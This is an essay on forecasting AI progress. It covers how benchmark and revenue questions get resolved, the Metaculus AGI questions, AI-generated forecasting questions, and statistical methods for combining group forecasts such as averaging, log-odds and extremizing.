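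Epoch AI first published the final AI score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Human testers had averaged 72.4%, so the correction would have changed the answer to "Will AI beat the human score?" from no to yes. Even the corrected comparison is unreliable, because the humans and the AI took somewhat different tests. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and kept revising the instructions afterwards, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

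Some of the information that respondents received was flawed. The survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, so someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14.1 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The survey also gave 35% as the best Cybench score, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the SWE-bench starting point for people who answered after the o3 announcement, but the organisers later said they didn't count that score.

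For later respondents, the starting score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 24%, which came from OpenAI's own testing of o3. The final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was only 18.7%. Forecasters who thought they were extending one trend line were therefore combining two sets of measurements.

The same model can get different scores on the same test, depending on the setup. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the perfect score. So a question about whether any model would reach 90%, "as verified by ARC Prize", would have resolved yes, while one that specified the standard setup would still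 be open. Both questions are reasonable, because an adapted setup is better for finding out what a model can do and a standard one is better for comparing models.

Revenue figures also depend on what is counted. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion. A month later Axios explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic counts its partner sales that way too, so a forecaster who adds the two companies' figures has to make sure that both use the same method. Earlier, after xAI bought the social network X, the AI Digest survey's organisers could no longer use xAI's total revenue and had to estimate how much of it came from AI.

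The organisers carried some of these lessons into their 2026 survey. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces a question from it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If METR replaces its set of tasks, the question switches to the new set, provided it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty". That clause would probably keep the question answerable, but someone would still have to decide what counts as comparable, so the question should also name that person.

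### Easy to settle or worth settling

A group could avoid most of these problems by asking only about fixed tests with automatic grading, but those tests often fail to measure what the group wants to know. SWE-bench Verified is easy to grade, yet a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog listed several reasons to distrust it. OpenAI considers the benchmark increasingly contaminated, because models have seen solutions during training. METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests. When their judgement replaced the automatic tests, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly fell from about 50 minutes to 8, so automatic grading could make the AI look six times as capable as expert review would.

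Strict criteria can also give an answer that everyone knows is wrong. The betting site Tradesports once ran a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the question resolved no. The resolution was fair under the rules but useless as a record of whether the launch had happened.

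A list of easily checked questions may also have a more systematic bias, making AI look closer to replacing people than it is. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster graded ten of her own predictions about what AI would do in 2026. AI was reaching the milestones somewhat faster than she had expected, but she was wary of concluding that everything would come sooner. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thought this also made them easier for AI. This is plausible, since developers can train a system much more effectively when they can tell automatically whether it succeeded.

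Her own list shows how hard it is to specify the messier tasks. One prediction was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Every component seemed to exist, but she couldn't find an example of an AI doing the whole thing, so she called the result unclear. Another was about AI writing a mathematics paper from scratch that "could get published" in a top journal. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. She decided AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". Changing "could get published" to "a journal has accepted" would remove most of the doubt, but the answer would then depend on journals' policies and review times.

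Groups can ask more than one kind of question about the same claim. For the claim about software engineers, they could ask for the SWE-bench score each year, run the trial once, and ask a named panel in 2028 whether AI does most of the work of a typical engineer. If the benchmark score rises sharply but the panel says no, the group has learned that the benchmark was a poor substitute, which it couldn't have learned from the benchmark alone.

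### The AGI questions on Metaculus

Two of the best-known questions in AI forecasting face this trade-off. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked in January 2020 when a single system would pass four tests. The system must do well on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. It must also learn a classic Atari game and convince judges that it is human in the kind of Turing test that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest.

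These tests must have looked demanding in 2020. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarised a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, which counted all of them as met except the 1980s Atari game. The date that newspapers report as the arrival of AGI may therefore depend on that game. But Mollick credited each of the three successes to a different OpenAI model, while the question requires one system to pass every test.

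The Turing test part of the AGI question relied on the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had to resolve as ambiguous. The AGI question can still be resolved because it accepts a similar test, but someone now has to decide which tests are similar enough.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a higher standard in August 2020. According to Manifold's copy of the question, a "single unified software system" has to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges are told to ask difficult questions. Other criteria include a complex manual task, so the system also needs a robot body. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would transform the economy without settling the question. Somebody also has to build and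 test a qualifying system, and companies that want their assistants to be open about being AI have little reason to train one to pass as human for two hours.

The crowd's medians have moved a lot within a year:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The June figure comes from a list of Metaculus questions, and the October 2026 figures come from a later version of that list, when each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The middle half of the crowd's probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. According to Lee, the LEAP panel's median for its own version of AGI was 2050. LEAP asked different people, and its definition is also much more demanding than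 a Turing test and an Atari game.

Some people think even the harder Metaculus question is too easy. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles it will not really be AGI, though the market is tiny, so the figure is weak evidence. The market's creator will resolve it by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI. That may be closer to what most people want to know, but forecasters have to predict one stranger's opinion.

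### Who decides

The simplest option is to have the author of a forecast judge it. The author knows what the forecast meant but usually wants it to have been right. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives a reason for each grade and advises readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". Some of the full hits deserve suspicion too. In 2021 the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the accuracy of the best large one, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It counted this forecast as a hit on the basis of a model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which meets neither condition.

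The report also says that it never edits a forecast after publication. Yet according to its scorecard, it broadened a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips, so that building one would also count, and then graded the prediction as a hit. Readers can see this only because the report publishes its reasons, which is more than most forecasters do. But they would be unwise to compare its 48% rate of full hits with the record of a forecaster graded by an outside judge.

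Eli Lifland decided how the AI Digest survey's questions resolved and chose the scoring method. To limit the conflict of interest, he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. This was a good idea, but several of his colleagues competed under their own names. It would have been better still if someone with no colleagues in the contest had resolved at least the disputed questions.

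Even an impartial judge can struggle to settle a question if its wording is loose. The 2016 survey included a milestone called "write good Python code". In its example, the system had to write a sorting algorithm, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. In 2023 one grader counted the milestone as met by Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. An employee of AI Impacts, which had run the survey, disagreed, because Codex's training data had included plenty of sorting code. The grader replied that "given" referred to what the system received when someone asked it for the code. Both readings are reasonable, and the survey's text doesn't settle the matter.

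Such decisions can change how good the forecasters look. The grader first gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19 over 32 milestones. Readers then persuaded him to change two answers, on the game StarCraft and on explaining moves in games, which worsened the score to 0.21. If he had also counted the milestone on writing a high-school essay as met, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

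Forecasting platforms employ people to settle questions, usually by following the written rules closely. This makes decisions more consistent, but it also rewards forecasters who focus more on a question's wording than on the events it covers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complained that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He sees AI forecasters as a solution, because people can ask them anything without waiting for a platform to host the question. But anyone who wants to check the AI's answer later will still need resolution criteria.

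A small panel can handle questions that need judgement, and its members can correct one another's mistakes. It works best if the group appoints it at the start, because forecasters can then ask it about unclear cases while they can still change their forecasts. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of lab-grown meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, they disagreed about what counted as a restaurant and as regularly selling something, and had to find an arbiter, who wasn't sure even afterwards that the decision was right.

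### Letting AI write and settle the questions

The newest option is to have AI write the questions. The best evidence on how well this works is *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch, the company that had publicly dissented from *AI 2027*. Their system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned these into 14,073 rough questions, then added resolution criteria to each. Other agents checked whether each question was interesting, whether it was ambiguous, and whether an AI could settle it. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three checks. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025.

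In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the system had answered two questions that it should have annulled.

The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be annulled, so the researchers estimated that about 4% of all their questions were faulty, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. They concluded that the system matches or exceeds human question writers. It does seem to match them, but three cases are too few to show that it is better, since the plausible range runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which gives more time for something to go wrong. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the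 system's questions rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The AI agents tended to make mistakes on questions that required searching a database through a form, and on questions about obscure events that didn't happen. A United States attack on Greenland would have been in the news, so the absence of reports is good evidence that there wasn't one, but it is weak evidence about whether a government office has added five names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents also tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source, and on their own they would not have annulled any questions. For one question about grants listed on a government web page, Gemini answered from the current page. Depending on its instructions, Opus either looked up archived copies from the right period or found that it couldn't verify the answer.

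Several of these weaknesses would matter for questions about AI progress, where a search result can make a score from an unofficial test setup look official, or a score on five tasks out of seven look complete. None of the study's twelve topic groups was about AI, so its error rate may not apply to AI questions. The two AI models that helped with the grading gave different answers to the birthday party question from Planned Obsolescence. Claude Fable answered that an AI had probably organised a party without anybody reporting it, and OpenAI's Sol answered that this probably hadn't happened yet.

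AI can still save a lot of work. Even with AI assistance, the expert took an average of 13 minutes to check a question by hand, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 disagreements and a random 100 of the others would take about 50 hours. The random sample is essential because copies of the same model can all make the same mistake. For a group with twenty questions about AI, a person can check every answer in an afternoon. That person should have no forecasts in the contest and should publish each proposed answer with the exact source and test setup. There should then be a few weeks for objections before anyone calculates a score.

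## Turning separate judgements into one group forecast

Once a group has a question that somebody will be able to settle, it needs a way to combine its members' opinions into a single number. In a good procedure, members first write down their estimates privately. They then exchange evidence and reasons, revise their estimates in private, and combine the revised numbers with a formula they chose in advance. Many groups start with discussion, which is risky because it can spread one member's mistake as easily as one member's knowledge.

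### Private estimates

Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, so that their average is 75%. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Member at 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Member at 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.085 | 0.585 |
| Score of the 75% forecast | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

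The gain is the same either way, and it equals the variance of the two forecasts. Each lies 0.15 from the mean, and 0.15² = 0.0225. The same holds for any number of forecasts *p* with mean *m*, whatever the outcome *o*:

(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*p* − *o*)² − average of (*p* − *m*)²

The group's error equals its members' average error minus their diversity. This follows from algebra, so it is true of every group, including badly informed ones. The best member can still be more accurate than the mean, and in the example the member who forecast 90% is much more accurate if the event happens. Recruiting people with odd opinions won't necessarily help, since someone who guesses at random adds diversity but can add even more error.

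Averaging works best when group members make independent errors, and their errors stop being independent once they see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, seated in separate cubicles. The students answered six factual questions five times each, including how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's mean on another two, and every answer on the last two. They earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, and nothing for agreeing.

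When students could see other answers, their own converged, but the group's error barely changed. The truth also ended up further from the middle of the twelve sorted answers, so a range around the middle had to include about one more answer on each side to contain it. The students also became more confident. Confident agreement in such a group would therefore be almost no evidence that its answer was right.

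Copying others can be sensible for each individual. Suppose members vote yes or no in turn, starting from even odds, and each has a private clue that points the right way two times in three. If the first two vote yes, the third should vote yes even with a clue that points to no, because two clues outweigh one. So should everyone after that. A unanimous vote by ten people may then reflect only two people's evidence, and one time in nine the first two clues are both wrong and the whole group votes the wrong way. Economists call this an information cascade. Stating probabilities instead of votes makes cascades less likely, because the next person learns more from a cautious 55% than from a bare "yes", but still can't see how much of the 55% came from earlier speakers.

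Something similar may have happened to the Blue Chip survey of professional economists in the United States. In *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, Ferderer and Freedman (2016) examined the survey's forecasts of economic growth from the late 1970s to 2011. The variance among forecasters fell by more than 70%, yet the average forecast became less accurate at horizons of 18 to 24 months. If forecasters agreed more only because the economy had become easier to predict, their errors should have fallen too. Ferderer and Freedman's explanation is that forecasters had come to share ideas and software. By the early 1990s, one firm was openly sharing its computer model and encouraging others to use the Blue Chip average as a starting point.

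Ferderer and Freedman admit that the evidence about causes is largely anecdotal, and the period they study ends just after a severe recession that few forecasters saw coming. But the example shows that keeping estimates private achieves very little if every member runs the same model. A group that wants independent forecasts of AI progress has to recruit people who use different methods, and some of them will be less accurate on their own.

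### Exchanging evidence

Keeping members apart also has a drawback, because it stops them from sharing evidence. Suppose three people are forecasting whether a company will release a new model by June. They start from even odds, and all three know about a chip shortage that cuts the odds to 1 to 3. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, and each of these facts doubles the odds. Separately, they all arrive at odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. If they pooled their evidence, the odds would be 8 to 3, or about 73%.

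Averaging three forecasts of 40% can only give 40%, so to reach 73% the members have to tell one another their facts. Groups are often bad at this. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) cite earlier research which found that teams tend not to look for information that only one member has, or for evidence against the view they favour. In the example, everyone can discuss the chip shortage, so it may take up the whole meeting. If it does, the members will still forecast 40%, but with more confidence because they all agree.

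Mellers and colleagues then ran the best-known test of whether discussion helps anyway. Their Good Judgment Project was one of five university groups in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, they randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25. Some people in each condition also got about 45 minutes of training. About 1,600 people took part in these conditions, and the researchers scored them on 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

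The table gives average scores for people without the training, on questions open for at least a month. The scores are half the originals, which use Brier's 0-to-2 scale.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.21 | 0.195 | 0.15 |
| In a team | 0.21 | 0.165 | 0.11 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, but working in a team helped much more, mostly after the first week, when members had had time to share news and argue about it. Copying is unlikely to explain the gain, because the team website didn't systematically display members' forecasts. Team members who commented more were also somewhat more accurate, though this may be because people who know more have more to say. Teams also received extra instruction in working together, including how to explain forecasts and criticise them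 constructively, so a group that just opens a chat channel shouldn't expect the same benefit.

Team discussion will also sometimes push forecasts further in the wrong direction. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone, though one result proves little.

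In the Zurich experiment, Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's average, whereas Mellers and colleagues measured individuals' scores, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. According to the formula above, members' average error is the group's error plus their diversity. In Zurich, diversity fell and the group's error hardly changed, so the students must have become more accurate on average. They moved towards the middle, which doesn't improve a group forecast that already averages their answers. The team scores in the Good Judgment Project don't settle whether averaging a team's forecasts beats averaging those of the same number of people working alone. Still, the gap between teams and people who saw only numbers suggests that exchanging reasons has a benefit beyond copying.

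The answer probably varies from group to group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how centralised the group is and how its first estimates are distributed. A dominant member can improve the average when most people start wrong in the same direction, but can worsen it when their errors would have cancelled. The group usually can't know in advance which case applies.

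### When discussion changes nobody's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to find out whether experts and superforecasters could agree on the risks facing humanity. Its 169 participants went through four stages of deliberation. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

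The forecasts changed very little over four months of this. The median superforecaster ended up giving a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. The organisers counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. They asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still hadn't changed their minds, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

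When the organisers told superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose only to 1%, so the gap wasn't mainly about whether advanced AI was coming. The two groups also gave similar forecasts for AI's scores on three benchmarks in 2030. They seem to have disagreed about what high scores would mean and what powerful AI would do, and few of the tournament's questions could have settled that disagreement.

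Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, blamed the tournament's format. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of them. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial machine learning expertise. His main success was with a person who thought AI couldn't understand causality but softened after he recommended some reading. That person probably had several other objections that the two of them never got round to discussing.

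Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Both explanations could be right. Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 102 days, so its forecasters regularly found out how they had done, while forecasters in the XPT will get no such feedback on extinction by 2100.

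A combined XPT forecast would mean very little. The average of 0.38% and 3% is about 1.7%, which would represent neither camp's view, and the median of all 169 people's forecasts would depend on how many people the organisers happened to recruit from each camp. When a group splits like this, it should publish both figures and a short statement of what the two sides disagree about, although readers who wanted one number won't get it.

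### Private revision

After the discussion, members should again write down their numbers without seeing anyone else's. Otherwise the first person to speak, or the most senior, can pull everyone towards one figure while they are weighing the evidence. The reason they record for each revision should be about the evidence. For example, learning that a data centre has been delayed is a good reason to move from 60% to 45%. Members don't need to lower their numbers because everyone else seemed lower, since averaging already takes those lower forecasts into account.

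The organiser should keep both sets of estimates and score them once the question resolves, which takes little work and shows whether the discussion improved the forecast. If the average of the second estimates is no more accurate than the average of the first over a few dozen questions, the group can stop holding the meetings. Members can't judge this by how confident they feel, because the Zurich students grew more confident while their groups' estimates got no more accurate.

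Members who barely change their answers between rounds, after seeing other people's, may know more than the rest. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using that resistance to improve the combined estimate. But stubborn people don't change their answers either. Almost everyone in the XPT resisted, so the method would have had little basis for telling members apart.

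Someone has to ask forecasters to revise, because most people won't do it unprompted. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, forecasters made an average of only 1.5 predictions per question, although the website encouraged them to update as often as they liked. Old forecasts can be badly wrong. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. A second round takes more of everyone's time and some members will drop out, so a group with many questions may want to reserve it for the few that matter most.

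### Choosing a formula

Suppose five members settle on final forecasts of 2%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The group could combine these in several reasonable ways. The last column shows the results if the lowest forecast is 0.1% instead of 2%.

| Method | Lowest forecast 2% | Lowest forecast 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 60% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Mean of log-odds | 55% | 40% |
| Mean with triple weight on the lowest forecaster | 44% | 43% |

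The same five forecasts can therefore produce a group forecast anywhere from 44% to 70%, depending on the formula. A group that chooses its formula after seeing the forecasts can steer the result, so it should publish the formula before anyone submits a forecast.

The median ignores how far away the extreme forecasts are, which protects the group forecast against mistakes and insincere answers. Lorenz and colleagues had to remove several answers from students who had entered absurdly large numbers to see how far they could push the mean. Another student had apparently confused metres with kilometres. But the median also ignores an outlier who knows something the others don't. If the member at 2% has just heard that the company has cancelled the project, the median is still 70%.

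The mean and median differ most for quantities that could be ten or a hundred times bigger than people expect. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The students' first guesses had a mean of 838 and a median of 170. For assaults, the right answer was 9,272, the mean was 135,051 and the median was 4,000. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, was closer for assaults, at 6,039. Forecasts of AGI are skewed in the same way because a few people give dates centuries away. If anyone answers "never", the group has no mean date, but a median can still be used with both kinds of answer.

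If members assign probabilities to a range of dates, the group also has to decide whether to average the dates or the probabilities. Suppose one member is nearly certain of 2028 and another of 2036. Averaging their dates gives 2032, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives 2028 and 2036 about a 50% chance each, which represents the disagreement better but is much more spread out than either member's view. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that this extra spread can leave the combined forecast badly calibrated.

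Averaging log-odds means converting each probability to odds, taking the logarithm, averaging, and converting back. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 98% is odds of 49 to 1. Independent evidence multiplies odds, so it adds on the log scale. This method also gives extreme forecasts more weight than a simple mean does. Moving one forecast from 2% to 0.1% barely changes the mean, but it cuts the odds by a factor of about 20 and lowers the log-odds average by 15 points. This is useful if the member has good reason to be that sure. But a single forecast of 0% or 100% determines the result whatever everyone else says, and the early 100% forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were wrong about three times in ten. Groups that use log-odds therefore usually need to limit forecasts to a range, such as 1% to 99%.

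Weighting members by past accuracy is attractive because forecasting skill seems to last. Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, the original superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. If they had only been lucky, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second year. Instead, their error score in the last week of a question was 0.035, against 0.08 for ordinary teams. Some of that advantage may have come from working with other good forecasters. The project's best formula for combining forecasts weighted forecasters differently and discounted older forecasts.

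However, weighting forecasters by their past accuracy requires a long enough track record. With only ten resolved questions, the weights would mostly reward luck, and skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting the effects of AGI. For example, the XPT's short-range results have not shown which camp to trust about extinction. Equal weights are a sensible default until the group has many resolved questions of the kind it wants to forecast.

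Some groups let the chair read everyone's reasoning and choose a number. A test with AI forecasters suggests that this can make the forecast less accurate. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had several copies of an AI system research the same question separately. A simple mean of their forecasts was hard to beat. When the researchers asked an AI to read all the forecasts, weigh them and produce its own estimate, it was substantially less accurate than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. The AI did better when asked to find the points on which the forecasters disagreed and search for the relevant facts. A human chair could do the same between the two private rounds and let the formula combine the forecasts.

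### When the average is too cautious

Suppose two people start from even odds and each separately reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by four. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they both read the same report, the combined forecast should be 80%, the same as their average.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with coins. A basket holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Someone takes out a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads. An observer who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. If a second observer saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be 2/3. But if the second observer saw a separate flip of the same coin, also heads, their combined forecast should be 4/5.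 Each observer's own forecast is 2/3 in both cases, so no formula that uses only the individual forecasts can always give the right combined forecast.

Averaging forecasts gives too much weight to public knowledge, however large the group, a bias that Ferderer and Freedman describe. Imagine that a hundred people all know a published AGI date of 2035, and that each finds independent private evidence pointing, with some error, to about 2029. Each sensibly chooses a date halfway between the two, roughly 2032. The average is also roughly 2032 because it includes the published date a hundred times, even though a hundred independent pieces of evidence would justify a date very close to 2029.

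Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved a general result about this. If the members of a group are each perfectly calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average that uses at least two of them is not calibrated. The two people with independent evidence show what goes wrong. Suppose that over many questions, half of which turn out yes, each of them says either 80% or 20% and is calibrated:

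| Their forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 20% | 6% |

Each person has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Averaging their forecasts improves this to 0.131, and replacing the averages with the true frequencies would improve it to 0.118. The average is better than either person's forecast but still too close to 50%.

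To prove this, let E be the average over many questions. A calibrated forecast *p* satisfies E[*p* × *o*] = E[*p*²], because when the forecast is, say, 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. Let *m* be the mean of several calibrated forecasts. Then E[*m* × *o*] is the average of the members' E[*p*²]. By the formula at the start of this section, with *o* set to 0, that equals E[*m*²] plus the average variance among the members. If *m* were calibrated, E[*m* × *o*] would equal E[*m*²], so the variance would have to be zero. The average is therefore miscalibrated whenever the members disagree, although their disagreement is also what makes averaging worthwhile. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), averages tend to become more underconfident as the crowd becomes more diverse.

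The usual remedy is extremizing, which means moving the average away from 50%. One common formula turns a probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 1, the forecast stays the same. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and 80% becomes 94%. Setting *a* to 2 is exactly right for the two people with separate evidence, but *a* should be 1 if they had read the same report. Satopää and colleagues showed more generally that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the members' information overlaps. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible curve with two adjustable parameters, which the group fits to its past forecasts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extended this curve to forecasts that give a range of values, such as possible dates.

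Extremizing works well when there are many past questions to fit it to. The Good Judgment Project's best formula included it, and Alur and colleagues found that it helped their AI forecasters considerably, since AI systems tend to hedge and may give 60% when the evidence supports 85%. But it can easily go wrong, because the theorem assumes calibrated members and most real ones are overconfident, as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were on average. Averaging overconfident forecasts can accidentally produce one that is close to calibrated, and extremizing would then make it overconfident.

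Extremizing can even move a forecast the wrong way. In the chip shortage example, three people each gave a forecast of 40%, but their combined evidence supported 73%. Extremizing their average with *a* = 2 gives 31%, because the formula uses 50% as the starting point, while the evidence they shared had already brought them down to 25%. This matters for AI forecasts because many concern events that everyone initially considers unlikely. If several people independently raise their forecasts for such an event from 5% to 20%, their combined evidence may support much more than 20%, but standard extremizing would lower the group forecast below 20%.

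For most questions about AGI, nobody has enough resolved forecasts to estimate how much to extremize, so a group should probably publish the plain average and put its effort into finding out what information each member has. If it extremizes, it should fix the exponent in advance and also show the unadjusted figure, because an extremized number can fall outside the range of the members' forecasts.

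### Linked questions

The earlier example of three companies in a race showed that a group's medians may not add up to 100%. They can also mislead when someone multiplies them. Let X be the event that AI automates AI research by 2030, and Y the event that superintelligence follows within a year. Three members give these probabilities:

| | X | Y, if X happens | Both X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 90% | 20% | 18% |
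| Second member | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Third member | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Median | 80% | 80% | 18% |

The first member expects automation soon but thinks it won't lead to superintelligence quickly, and the second thinks automation is far off but would lead to superintelligence quickly. Both therefore doubt that the whole sequence will happen, even though two of the three members accept each step. A reader who multiplies the two medians of 80% will conclude that the group gives the sequence a 64% chance, when the group's median for the sequence is 18%.

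This makes the forecast very hard to check. If both events happen, a forecast of 64% gets a good Brier score of 0.13 and a forecast of 18% gets a poor one of 0.67. If they don't both happen, the 18% forecast looks good. A group that published only the two steps could truthfully claim either number afterwards.

Using means instead of medians doesn't solve the problem. The mean is 63% for each step, and multiplying the two gives 40%, but the mean for the whole sequence is 33%. Averaging the probabilities of complete outcomes does work. Here there are three outcomes: no X, X without Y, and both. The members' mean probabilities for these are 36.7%, 30% and 33.3%, which add up to 100%. The group can then calculate the chance of Y given X as 33.3 divided by 63.3, or 53%. The second member's 90% now counts for less than the others' answers, because that member thinks X will probably never happen.

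This method commits the group to using means, with the excessive caution described above. Extremizing the results separately brings back the contradictions. If three rival companies have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning a race, extremizing each with *a* = 2 gives 50%, 16% and 6%, which add up to only about 71%. The group would then have to rescale them. The number of outcomes also grows quickly. Ten linked yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody will give a considered probability for each. On an open website, different people answer each question, so the organiser often can't work out what any one person thinks about the combination.

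An easier remedy is to ask every member directly for the probability of the conclusion that matters most, along with the probabilities of the steps. The group then publishes the median of the direct answers as its forecast, labels the steps as explanation, and warns readers not to multiply their probabilities. In this case the forecast would be 18%. For a long scenario, the group can also publish each member's own chain of probabilities, so that readers can see which step each person doubts and check one consistent set of forecasts at a time.

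## Rewarding forecasters who share what they know

Discussion can improve a group forecast only if members share their evidence, and many forecasting contests penalize them for doing so. Suppose a prize goes to whichever of two people gets the better Brier score on one question, whether a company will release a new model by June. Both think a release is 50% likely. Then one learns that the company has booked a launch venue, which justifies raising the forecast to 80%.

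| | Keeps quiet | Tells the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Informed forecaster's chance of the prize | 80% | 50% (a tie, settled by a coin toss) |
| Average of the two forecasts | 65% | 80% |
| Expected Brier score of that average | 0.1825 | 0.16 |

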